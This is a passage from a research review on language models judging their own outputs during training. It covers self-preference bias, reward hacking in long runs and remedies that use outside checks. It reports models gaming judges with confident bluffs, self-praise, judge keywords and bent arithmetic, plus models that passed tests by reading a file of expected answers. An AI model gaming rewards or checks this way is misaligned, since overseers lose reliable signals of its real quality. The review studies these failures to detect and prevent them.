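| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The human scores showed no measurable improvement, so the bias grew because the models gave their own revisions better marks. In one example, a Yoruba sentence described four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes, but GPT-4's translation described four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes. Two revisions changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but kept the wrong animals and the reversed meaning. The score GPT-4 gave its own translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

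The revisions did make the text more fluent by another automatic measure, and the models may have been rewarding that fluency. The bias also grew on mathematics problems and on a task that required a text to include about 30 given words. On the word task, GPT-3.5's texts improved, but its own estimate of the improvement rose much faster.

These bias figures mix self-preference with general leniency, because the models mostly scored only their own translations. In a further test that separated the two, Xu and colleagues had three models score 100 translations from a different system, then paraphrase them and score the result. GPT-4 and Gemini scored the originals too harshly. After paraphrasing, the bias of all three models shifted in favour of the text, mainly because quality fell and their scores did not reflect the drop. As in the perplexity results, the wording affected the bias even though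 the content came from another system.

### Choosing from more candidates

Xu and colleagues also tested the selection step of a self-rewarding loop. Three open models translated each Yoruba sentence several times, scored their own translations and picked the best. The table shows how biased the scores were for different numbers of candidate translations.

| Candidates per sentence | DeepSeekMoE 16B | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 2 7B |
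|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

When Llama 2 chose among 32 candidate translations from Yoruba, it overrated its choices by almost 21 points on a 25-point scale, so it must have scored them near the top when they belonged near the bottom. Llama 2 barely reads Yoruba, which probably explains much of the error.

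Some growth would occur even with an unbiased judge. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and the judge's scores vary randomly around the true value, with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest of four scores will be about 2 points too high, and the highest of 32 about 4 points too high, because the top score is the one with the largest upward error. The same happens in refinement, where the model keeps a revision only if it gives the revision a higher score.

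This means the growing bias in the table does not show that the models increasingly prefer their own text. It is still a problem for training, because drawing more candidates gives the judge a better chance of finding a very good answer, but also of finding one that it badly overrates.

### Does training increase the bias?

Xu and colleagues suggest that training on the selected answers could increase the bias further, but they did not train any models. None of the studies in this section trained a model on its own judgements for several rounds and measured its self-preference after each round.

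Ordinary training does not seem to create the bias. *Beyond the Surface* found it in both base and instruction-trained models, and the trained versions were not generally more biased. Llama-3.1-8B's bias score fell from 25.6 points before instruction training to 0.2 after it. Part of that drop may reflect better judgement, since the base model had more bad answers to overrate. Panickssery and colleagues did increase self-preference through fine-tuning, but they trained the models to recognise their own text, which a self-judging loop does not directly do.

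Wu and colleagues measured an upward drift in grades, but they had no answers by other writers for comparison, so the drift can't show whether training makes a judge favour its own answers more. A direct test would have the judge from each round compare the current policy's answers with answers by people and other models. If the judge's preference for the policy's answers grew faster from round to round than that of independent human raters, training would be increasing the bias.

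### Remedies and the bias each one addresses

| Bias | Remedy | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring one's own wrong answer to a right one | Reasoning before the verdict | Fell from 57% to 19% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics, and from 73% to 69% for Llama-3.3-70B on general knowledge | Chen, Wei and colleagues |
| Preferring one's own style | Another model rewrites both answers in the same style | Bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B | Chen, Wang and colleagues |
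| Preferences that come from different training data | Fine-tuning two models on the same data | Biases of 2.1 and 1.1 points, against 6.1 and 7.6 for the developers' own instruction-trained versions | Chen, Wang and colleagues |
| Preferring one's own answer among equals | Comparing answers separately on five criteria and taking the majority | Average reduction of 31.5% in four models | Yang and colleagues |
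| Overrating one's own revisions | Criticism from a scorer that sees a reference translation | Bias fell and translations improved | Xu and colleagues |

The easiest remedy to add to a self-rewarding loop is to have the model reason before it judges, but how much this helps depends on the task. It helped most in mathematics and programming, where working through a solution can expose a mistake. When Yang and colleagues tried it on open-ended answers of equal quality, it sometimes made the bias slightly worse, perhaps because there was no mistake to find and the model only justified a preference it already had.

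Comparing answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity worked better there, but much of the average reduction in bias came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%. The other three models must have improved by less than 20% on average. A judge that prefers familiar phrasing could still favour it on several of these criteria.

Rewriting both answers in one style addresses that preference most directly, because it removes much of the difference in phrasing that the judge would otherwise reward. It reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, so the content of the answers may also play a part. Every answer also needs an extra rewriting step, for which *Beyond the Surface* used an outside model, DeepSeek-V3. A self-rewarding loop could use its own model instead, since both answers would still have similar phrasing, but the study did not test this.

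The scorer that Xu and colleagues used had the strongest effect on quality. It marked where GPT-4's errors were and how serious they were, but not how to correct them, and GPT-4 produced a nearly perfect translation of the sentence about the mice within two revisions. That success depended on a reference translation, a form of ground truth. Wataoka and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no ground truth, which is to use several judges and give less weight to any judge to which an answer is especially predictable. They have not tested it, and it would replace self-judgement with a panel of different models.

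## Long training runs against written grades: when scores rise and quality falls

A judge that overrates familiar phrasing can still improve a model for a while, because most of the answers it prefers are better. Its mistakes matter more as training goes on and fewer real improvements remain.

### Why longer training finds the judge's mistakes

A grade equals the true quality of the answer plus the judge's error, so training towards high grades favours both good answers and overrated ones. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for how this balance shifts after a small update under the usual objective, which rewards high grades and penalises drift. Average quality changes in proportion to the covariance between quality and grade, which measures how far the two rise and fall together across the policy's answers to a question. By the same formula,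 the average grade changes in proportion to the variance of the grades, which is never negative, so the average grade keeps rising as long as the answers get different grades.

Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of −0.5 with quality, so the judge tends to overrate worse answers. The table shows the changes in score and quality, per unit of update size, as the policy masters the task and its answers become more alike in quality.

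| Standard deviation of true quality | Change in average quality | Change in average grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.00 | +3.00 |
| 1 | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | +0.75 |
| 0.25 | −0.06 | +0.81 |

The judge is equally flawed in all four rows. In the first row, the answers differ so much in quality that the better ones still tend to get higher grades. In the last row, the differences between grades come mostly from the judge's errors, and the update makes the answers worse while the average grade rises.

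Quality falls in this example only because the grading errors favour worse answers. If the errors were unrelated to quality, the gains would fade but never reverse. In a real run, quality can fall when the model replaces careful work with a trick that raises its grades.

Motwani and colleagues also express the expected gain from letting the judge choose between two answers as the product of two factors. The first is the average difference in quality between the answers. The second is how far the judge's rate of picking the better answer exceeds 50%, with pairs that differ more in quality counting for more. If two answers differ by 2 points on average and the judge is right 70% of the time, the gain is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points. The gain becomes a loss if the policy learns to produce answers that make the judge choose wrongly most of the time.

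### A model that learned to get a yes

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model for long enough to see both the gains and the fall in quality. Their method, RLME, bases the reward for an answer on a model's reply to a question about it. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote six solutions to each GSM8K problem. The same model, with its current weights, then read the problem, the solution and the final result, and answered yes or no to the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log probability it gave to "yes".

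A solution that the judge gives a 90% chance of being right earns a reward of −0.11, while 50% earns −0.69 and 10% earns −2.30. Training subtracts the group's mean from each reward, as in GRPO, but does not divide by the standard deviation. If the judge gives four solutions a 90% chance, one 50% and one 10%, the first four score +0.46 each and the other two score −0.12 and −1.73. A solution that the judge clearly rejects therefore affects training much more than one it accepts.

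Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, close to that of an otherwise identical run that used ground truth as the reward. There was no run with random rewards, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the model's judgement. The base model may have been able to solve many of the problems but unable to give the answer in the required format.

Rentschler and Roberts also tried frozen judges. A frozen copy of Qwen3-4B-Base worked about as well as the judge that changed with the policy. With SmolLM3-3B or Gemma-3-4B as the judge, accuracy peaked and then began to decline.

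The researchers then continued the self-judged run long after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy eventually fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer excessively, and contained empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one problem, a customer has ordered $15 worth of food and needs to spend $18 for free delivery. The trained model gave the answer 12 before doing any working, then wrote that 18 − 18 + 12 = 12 and repeated 12 twice more.

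The text still resembles a solution to the problem, so someone skimming the output could miss the drop in quality. The collapse under majority voting looked different, because the model gave the same answer to every question.

The judge replied with a single word and no reasoning, which may have made it easier to fool. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a judge of code quality matched the reference scores for 51.9% of 54 code directories when it explained its reasons before scoring, and 42.6% when it gave the score first. The benefit is uncertain because the difference is only five directories and a model produced most of the reference scores.

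Adding more judges did not prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the rewards from the policy itself and three frozen models (Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo). The reward rose more smoothly, but the policy learned to produce stock phrases that most of the judges accepted, and accuracy fell again.

### How a few known answers prevented the fall

Showing the judge some correct answers worked much better. Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer in the judge's prompt for some of the problems, then asked the same question. Accuracy remained stable throughout the long run when they did this for 10% of problems and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

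They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help. Suppose the judge gives a confident bluff with a wrong result a 99% chance of being right, and a plainly written correct solution 80%. The bluff's reward is then 0.21 higher. If the judge is given the correct answer, it might give the bluff 0.1% and the correct solution 99%, which makes the correct solution's reward 6.9 higher.

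In this example, the known answers outweigh the advantage of bluffing once they cover about 3% of prompts. If the reward were the probability itself, they would have to cover 16%. In the real run, 1% was nearly enough, which suggests that bluffing had a smaller advantage than in the example.

The result comes from a small model on school-level mathematics, where a judge can easily compare the model's answer with the correct one. An essay has no single correct answer, so developers would need another reference, such as human grades.

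Early stopping can also avoid the collapse, but it doesn't fix the judge's weakness. As with majority voting, developers need ground-truth labels to choose the stopping point, and many tasks suited to written grades have none. The model they keep may already have learned some empty phrases that don't yet reduce its accuracy, and resuming training against the same judge would risk the same collapse. A small set of labels may therefore be more useful in the reward than for deciding when to stop, though developers would still need separate labels to check the result.

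### Changing the question for the judge

The judge's question also determines which shortcuts earn a reward. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in each problem during training, then replaced it with a random answer during testing. The model trained on ground truth and the model whose judge asked "Is the answer correct?" both learned to justify whatever answer was included. One problem gave 540 as the total number of downloads over three months. A model correctly calculated 366 twice, then changed the third month's figure from 126 to 300 to reach 540.

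A third model was graded on whether its whole solution led logically to an answer, even a wrong one. It got more than 80% of the test problems right despite the random answers. Ground truth for the final answers had not prevented the shortcut, because a model could get the right answer without solving the problem.

Asking a model a better question when it judges its own answers can improve its accuracy on some tasks and reduce it on others. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model to answer questions about short texts, using ground truth and its own judgement of whether the text supported the answer. On 300 questions whose texts contradict common knowledge, it scored 70.4%, against 61.8% for a model trained on ground truth alone. But on eight other sets of reading questions, it averaged 57.0%, against 62.1% for the model trained on ground truth alone.

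Nearly two-thirds of that loss came from one set, DROP, which often requires counting or arithmetic. Accuracy on DROP was 50.7% with ground truth alone and 24.2% with the added judgement, below the untrained model's 33.3%. The judge may have rejected calculated answers because the numbers did not appear in the text.

### Self-praise, stray symbols and stock phrases

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained a model to predict a computer system's response to an action, such as the output of a terminal command. A language model judge graded each prediction on five qualities, including factuality and realism. The trained model learned to insert praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions.

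The judge appears to have been a separate model, which suggests that a policy can learn to exploit a judge that doesn't share its weights. The team gives examples of the self-praise but doesn't report how often it occurred. To counter it, they told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fully determined, so that praise would not raise the score in those cases. They also hid the policy's reasoning from the judge and added program checks to the reward.

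Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories against a fixed list of criteria, as a comparison for their own method, which introduces the criteria gradually. The average grade rose almost to the maximum, but the model's win rate against its starting version did not improve consistently. Some stories contained stray strings of symbols that were not English. In one, a meaningless string interrupts a sentence about a reporter, and the story then continues as normal.

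The researchers say the cause was training on the model's own verification signal, so the judge was probably a copy of the trained model. They call the strings reward hacking, but it is unclear why a meaningless string would raise a grade. The judge may have ignored the strings, in which case training would not have discouraged them. A measure of repeated phrases also rose, from 11.5 for the starting model to 13.6.

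The same researchers trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, for 200 steps. Performance on the chosen criterion improved steadily, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. This can happen even when the judge is accurate, because it may grade the plot correctly while the rest of the story gets worse.

Wahi describes a related case in a system that rewrites a model's instructions without changing its weights. The model checked documents for compliance problems, and a judge from the same model family decided whether its explanations matched those of human reviewers. The system changed the instructions so that every explanation began with a block of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no better at finding problems.

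### Essays revised against the same model's grades

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that grades can also diverge from quality without any training. GPT-3.5 graded a college application essay and suggested changes, a second instance of GPT-3.5 rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. The researchers used 23 human-written essays, each in four versions of the experiment, and repeated the whole test with GPT-4. Three people graded each draft on the same criteria as the model, and no grader saw two drafts from the same sequence.

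GPT-3.5's grades rose and stayed high, while the human grades had fallen by the last revision. The model and the human graders agreed well only on grammar and punctuation, which continued to improve. GPT-4's grades also looked inflated, but the human grades rose in the later drafts. This is stronger evidence than the translation experiment by Xu and colleagues because it used human graders, while theirs relied mainly on automatic scores.

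A fresh instance of GPT-3.5 that saw only the current draft gave grades close to human ones. The inflation therefore depended on the judge taking part in the exchange, where it could see earlier drafts and feedback. The gap between model and human grades was clear when writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. With only 23 essays in each version of the experiment, the test could easily have missed a smaller gap.

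These results show that a model can produce text it overrates just by following its own comments. They cannot show what training does to a judge, because no weights changed. Most self-judging loops grade each answer without history, so their judges are more like the fresh instance, and this kind of inflation may not affect them. A loop that showed the judge earlier drafts or its own earlier grades would be more at risk.

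### Safety behaviour and values

None of these experiments measured whether self-judged training made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests or otherwise changed its values. Rentschler and Roberts tested mathematics and reading, and started from a base model that had no safety training to lose. The Qwen Team measured the accuracy of predictions, and Motwani and colleagues measured the quality of stories and health advice.

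Such changes are still worth testing for. RLME's training objective has no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so it does not protect behaviour that the judge does not grade. Rentschler and Roberts also warn that badly chosen questions could reward persuasiveness or conformity more than truth.

In Wahi's system, a faulty label marked a correct warning about missing tax clauses as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the model's instructions to raise the score. Although this error came from the label rather than the judge, a self-judging loop could weaken a safety rule in a similar way if its judge graded refusals as unhelpful.

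Two results indirectly support this concern. Pan and colleagues describe another experiment, with simulated readers and no changes to the model's weights, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement and the tweets became more toxic. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), which Motwani and colleagues cite, found that models trained to exploit harmless tasks also behaved badly in other ways. Neither result shows how large the effect would be in a self-judging loop.

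A direct test would give a safety-trained model the same harmful requests before and after self-judged training, then compare the change in its responses with the change after training on ground truth. Without that comparison, researchers could not separate the effect of self-judgement from the effect of further training.

### What to watch during a long run

A rising reward does not show that the model is improving. If the reward is an answer's win rate against other answers to the same question, the average reward is always 50%, whether or not the model improves. Developers therefore need other measures, each of which can miss something.

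| Measure | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out questions with known answers | Accuracy stalls or falls while the reward rises | Decline on other kinds of task |
| Blind human comparison with an earlier version | People no longer prefer the newer version | Small changes, and errors that people overlook |
| Answer length | Answers get longer or shorter with no gain in accuracy | Tricks that leave the length unchanged |
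| Repetition | The same phrases appear in more and more answers | Tricks with varied wording |
| Diversity | Answers to the same question become nearly identical | Whether they agree on a right answer or a wrong one |
| Spread of grades | Nearly every answer gets the top grade | Whether the answers improved or the judge became more generous |

The first two measures are the most informative, but they need large samples. Some of Wahi's held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so one case changed the result by 12 to 25 percentage points. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the standard error is about 2 points with 200 questions and 1 point with 1,000. For human comparisons, Motwani and colleagues had three professional annotators each compare 500 pairs of stories in random order, while Yuan and colleagues' test used 50 requests.

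Wahi also recommends adding test cases that no honest answer can pass, so that a perfect score suggests cheating. The idea came from a contract test in which one of the 47 cases accidentally had an absurd expected answer. The models still passed all 47 because they had found a file containing the expected answers. Without access to the file, they passed 68.1%.

Developers could test a self-judging loop by having each round's judge grade the same set of wrong solutions, some padded with confident phrases. If later judges accept more of them, the judge has become easier to fool, even if the policy has not yet learned to exploit it. A frozen judge would grade this set the same way every time, so developers would also have to add wrong answers from the latest policy.

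## Experiments and developers' reports: self-judging combined with outside checks

Rentschler and Roberts nearly prevented a collapse by showing the judge the correct answer for 1% of problems. Other researchers have combined self-judging with other outside help, such as grading criteria written by people, a second model as judge, or expert labels. Papers sometimes describe these systems as free of external supervision, so readers may want to check who wrote the criteria, which model applied them and where ground truth was used.

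### A model that checks its own arithmetic

An experiment by He and colleagues used very little outside help. They trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. With 3, 7, 8 and 25 and a target of 76, one solution is 25 × 3 + 8 − 7. Four numbers allow up to 7,680 expressions (24 orders, 64 combinations of operators and five ways to place the brackets), but checking one takes only a few steps of arithmetic, and the judge needs no information beyond the puzzle itself.

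The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. Each model wrote an expression, then worked through a list of checks and gave a verdict of true or false, which served as the reward. Of two comparison runs, one used a confidence reward (the average log-probability of the answer) and the other used ground truth from a scoring program.

Both models became more accurate with self-checking than with the confidence reward. Reward accuracy fell around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of correct expressions kept rising. He et al. think the policy was learning to fool the judge while reward accuracy fell, and they take the recovery as evidence that the policy was really learning to solve the puzzles.

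The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and it is fairly weak. A judge that accepted every expression would have a reward accuracy above 50% whenever more than half the expressions were right. The confidence reward is also easy to outperform, since it led to repetition in the same team's earlier runs. A run with random rewards would have shown how much of the gain depended on the judge's verdicts.

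The scoring program's role is also not entirely clear. He and colleagues mention it when they explain how they computed rewards, but elsewhere they say that the reward used in training was the model's own verdicts. They probably used the program only for the ground-truth run and the measurements.

He et al. classify self-checking as an external reward and argue that such rewards stay reliable however good the policy becomes. That is true of a compiler or a proof checker, but here a language model did the checking, and its accuracy fell for a time.

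The wording of the checking prompt also mattered for the smaller base model, which improved with only one of two prompts. Both listed the rules of the puzzle, but the successful one also told the model not to look for its own solution. Qwen3-1.7B, the version already trained to follow instructions, learned with either prompt. It started above 60% accuracy and ended above 80%.

### Criteria from people, comparisons by a frozen copy

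No rules settle whether a story is good. For stories, Motwani and colleagues developed Rubric Curriculum RL (RcRL), in which a frozen copy of the starting model judges each story using a rubric, a list of grading criteria that people wrote. The judge has no reference answers.

The policy writes eight stories for each prompt, and the judge compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest equally, so with four criteria each older one counts for 1/6. Judging takes a lot of compute, because eight stories make 28 pairs and a full list of 13 criteria therefore requires 364 comparisons per prompt.

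Before training, the researchers measured how well models could pick out their own best stories. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each wrote several stories and chose one by pairwise comparison. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen stories with others that the same model had written. The chosen stories won more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. Their win rate rose with the number of candidates and was higher for the larger model. Most earlier measurements of the generation-verification gap used questions with definite answers. These results are evidence that the gap also exists in open-ended writing, although quality was judged by another language model.

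With RcRL, Qwen3-4B kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, while the run with a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred. Human annotators preferred the trained model's stories over those of the starting model 70.5% of the time. This is much stronger human evidence than Yuan and colleagues had for self-rewarding, but the annotators did not compare RcRL with the fixed rubric.

For that comparison, Motwani and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to judge stories written in response to prompts from FictionBench. They also tested the method on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, each with grading criteria.

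| How the judge scores answers | How training uses the criteria | Win rate against the starting model, stories (%) | Improvement on HealthBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | All at once | 57.5 | 8.3 |
| Comparisons | All at once | 69.6 | Not reported |
| Grades | Added gradually | 55.7 | 13.4 |
| Comparisons | Added gradually | 73.9 | 14.6 |

For stories, most of the gain came from comparing answers instead of grading them. Adding the criteria gradually contributed another 4.3 points, but results varied more than that with the order of the criteria, from 73.9% to 81.0% wins across three orders. Each test also used only 40 pairs of stories, which GPT-5.2 compared seven times each, so chance could explain a difference of a few points.

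On HealthBench, adding the criteria gradually helped much more than comparing answers. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can grade health answers reliably because the criteria are concrete, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects. The criteria for grading a plot are less concrete. In a separate writing test, Claude 4.5 Opus, another outside judge, graded the trained model's stories slightly lower than the starting model's, but chose the trained model's stories in 59% of direct comparisons.

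The HealthBench experiment also used outside information, although it had no reference answers. The researchers based their 13 general criteria on the benchmark's own grading criteria, so training rewarded the kinds of things the test measures.

RcRL's gains also depended on letting the policy move far from its starting point. When Motwani and colleagues added a penalty for drift, a common safeguard, the win rate on FictionBench fell to 50.5%, which is no improvement.

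### When the model writes the criteria

A fixed list of criteria stops being useful once every answer satisfies it. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a model to write new criteria as the policy improves. The criteria writer and the policy share the same base model, but each has its own small set of added weights.

For each question, the policy writes several answers and the criteria writer writes several rubrics. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, judges whether each answer meets each criterion. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics. The criteria writer gets a higher reward when its criteria distinguish between the answers, cover different qualities, resemble HealthBench's criteria and help the policy revise its answers.

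Ding and colleagues also tested a version they call fully self-supervised, which doesn't use HealthBench's criteria. Instead, the criteria writer is rewarded when a revised answer scores higher on the writer's own criteria. A criterion can therefore earn a high reward even if it has nothing to do with quality. Suppose a criterion asks for an even number of paragraphs, and two of four answers meet it. The criterion earns a high reward because it separates the answers as widely as possible and the other two answers are easy to revise to meet it.

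The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. RaR-Medicine is a second medical benchmark, and FollowBench tests whether a model can satisfy several instructions at once.

| Training | HealthBench, hard questions (%) | RaR-Medicine (%) | FollowBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then HealthBench's fixed criteria | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
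| Fine-tuning, then EvoRubrics with HealthBench's criteria as a guide | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then EvoRubrics without them | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

Without HealthBench's criteria, the model still improved greatly on that benchmark but ended well below the original model on the other two. Much of this loss came from the initial fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Later training without the criteria did not repair the loss, while training guided by them more than made up for it. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

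"Self-supervised" here describes only how the model learned to write criteria. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged every answer, both during training and in the tests. If the policy had learned to exploit one of this judge's errors, its test scores could have risen too.

The self-supervised criteria writer did not become a good judge of answers either. On RubricBench, which uses a model's criteria to choose the better of two answers, its accuracy rose from 48.9% to 51.0%, about the same as guessing.

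### A smaller judge and a shared model

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents RACE, which uses less outside help. A single Qwen3-8B model writes both the answers and the criteria. The judge is a much smaller, frozen Qwen3-1.7B, and the training prompts have no reference answers.

RACE trains the criteria writer on questions where the judge gives nearly equal scores to answers that differ in wording or meaning. For each question, it stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. It then rewards new criteria that widen the gap between the two scores without reversing their order.

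The weakness is that the old scores decide which answer counts as better. If the judge ranked the two answers in the wrong order, the new criteria are rewarded for strengthening the mistake. If all the answers had the same score, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which counts as better. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, a gap of 0.05 in that arbitrary direction is then enough to earn the full reward.

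After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge. A model trained on fixed criteria from Qwen3-8B averaged 70.1%, and one trained on fixed criteria from GPT-4.1 averaged 71.0%. EvoLM, an earlier system that alternates every 50 steps between training the answers and training the criteria, averaged 71.3%. The main comparison doesn't include Qwen3-8B's scores before training, so readers can't tell from it how much any of these methods improved the model.

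RACE's gains over EvoLM may come partly from better timing. RACE switches to training the criteria when too many answers get similar high scores, while EvoLM follows a fixed schedule. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on EvoLM's schedule, the share of questions on which every answer got the same reward rose to 44% by step 1,000. Such questions give GRPO no training signal. With RACE, the share was about 25% overall.

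Chen and colleagues tested how well judges could identify better answers when they used criteria from RACE or EvoLM. The choice of judge made a much bigger difference than the training of the criteria.

| Benchmark and judge | EvoLM's criteria (%) | RACE's criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, Qwen3-1.7B | 32.2 | 35.0 |
| JudgeBench, GPT-5.4 | 57.9 | 62.2 |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen3-1.7B | 46.0 | 49.2 |
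| RewardBench 2, GPT-5.4 | 63.4 | 65.7 |

RACE's criteria improved the scores by 2 to 4 points, whereas replacing the judge, Qwen3-1.7B, with GPT-5.4 improved them by 16 to 27, so good criteria help little when the judge applies them badly.

### Adjusting the criteria while an outside model judges

*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes CoCA, a system that adjusts the difficulty of criteria supplied with the questions. The policy answers each question both with and without seeing the criteria. If every answer meets a criterion, a language model makes it stricter. For example, a criterion requiring a medical answer to mention side effects might become one requiring it to name the most serious ones. If no answer meets the criterion, even when the policy can see it, the language model relaxes it.

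When the policy meets a criterion only if it can see that criterion, CoCA adds extra training to make it behave more that way even when the criteria are hidden. With CoCA, Qwen3-4B's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 45.4 to 61.9 out of 100. Training on the original criteria raised it to 59.4, so CoCA added only 2.5 points, and some of those may come from the extra training rather than from the changed criteria.

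In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that changing the criteria may not be enough, because how a system combines scores also matters. For example, if an otherwise well-written answer includes invented statistics, a new criterion for supporting evidence might barely lower its overall score, while a separate deduction for unsupported claims could lower it a lot.

EvoRS therefore has an AI agent review the whole scoring system every five training steps. The agent looks at recent answers and their scores, proposes changes and tests them on stored answers before adopting any. A separate 27-billion-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, applies the criteria. Li and colleagues report gains of 2.1 points in writing and 4.8 in roleplay over the starting policy. Testing changes on the same stored answers is sensible because it shows whether a revision fixes the problem without spoiling scores that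 were already right.

The table shows who supplied the judgement in each experiment.

| System | Source of the criteria | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checking on Countdown | People, through the prompt | The model itself |
| RcRL | People | A frozen copy of the starting model |
| RACE | The model being trained | Frozen Qwen3-1.7B |
| EvoRubrics without HealthBench's criteria | The model being trained | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
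| CoCA | The dataset, with later changes by a language model | A fixed language model |
| EvoRS | An AI agent that revises the scoring system | Qwen3.5-27B |

RACE, EvoRubrics, CoCA and EvoRS all change the criteria during training, but none trains the judge that applies those criteria. Their results therefore provide little evidence on whether a judge can improve along with the policy, as Yuan and colleagues hoped. According to Chen and colleagues, Rubric-ARM does update its judge, but it uses preference labels.

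### DeepSeekMath-V2: expert labels first, automatic labels later

He and colleagues cite *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as further support for self-checking. The report describes a model that writes mathematical proofs and grades them itself. Checking the final answer is not enough to grade a proof, because every step has to be sound and many proof problems have no final answer.

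Human experts scored proofs of competition problems as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for serious flaws. DeepSeek then trained a judge, which it calls a verifier, to describe any faults in a proof and predict the experts' score.

With this reward alone, the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while describing faults that did not exist. Experts therefore also rated the verifier's descriptions, and DeepSeek used their ratings to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults are real. It resembles the meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding, but it learned from human labels. When DeepSeek added the meta-verifier's ratings to the verifier's reward, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the descriptions rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted proof scores as accurately as before.

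DeepSeek then trained the policy to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. The verifier's score for the proof makes up 76% of the reward. The other 24% depends on how closely the policy's own score matches the verifier's and on whether the faults it reports are real. If the verifier gives a proof 0, the policy can still earn up to 0.24 for reporting the flaws, but it earns nothing for claiming that the proof is perfect. In Rentschler and Roberts's self-judged run, by contrast, a model could earn a high reward for a wrong answer if it judged that answer to be right.

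DeepSeek rewarded honest self-assessment because, before this training, the policy often rated its proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find faults in them. Accurate self-assessment also helps after training, when the model can keep revising a proof until it finds no more faults.

As the policy improved, its proofs became harder for experts to grade, so DeepSeek automated the labelling. The verifier assessed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported. A proof got a low score only if enough of these checks confirmed a fault. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the experts' labels entirely. By then the system was training largely on its own judgements, but it still relied on a verifier and a meta-verifier that had learned from people.

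The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a difficult contest for university students, when it could generate and check many proofs per problem. These results show that self-grading can work as part of a very capable system, but not how much it contributed, because DeepSeek doesn't report an otherwise identical run without the self-assessment reward. DeepSeek also doesn't train separate models on the automatic labels and on continued expert labels to compare the two.

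### Kimi K2: a critic that keeps learning from verifiable tasks

Unlike proofs, answers to open-ended requests such as creative writing are not simply right or wrong. *Kimi K2* (2025), by the developer Moonshot AI, describes a large general-purpose model that also judges its own answers to such requests. The model compares its answers in pairs, using criteria that Moonshot wrote.

The critic has two outside sources of information besides these criteria. Moonshot first trained it on public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating it with the policy's answers to tasks whose results a program can verify. Moonshot wanted to keep the critic's judgement current as the policy changed, and to use ground truth from verifiable tasks to improve its judgement of other tasks.

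A critic trained on verifiable tasks may not become better at judging other tasks. Practice at recognising wrong calculations could make it more careful about facts and logic in an essay, but seems less likely to help with humour or style. The critic could also become very accurate on verifiable tasks and still favour long or familiar answers on the rest.

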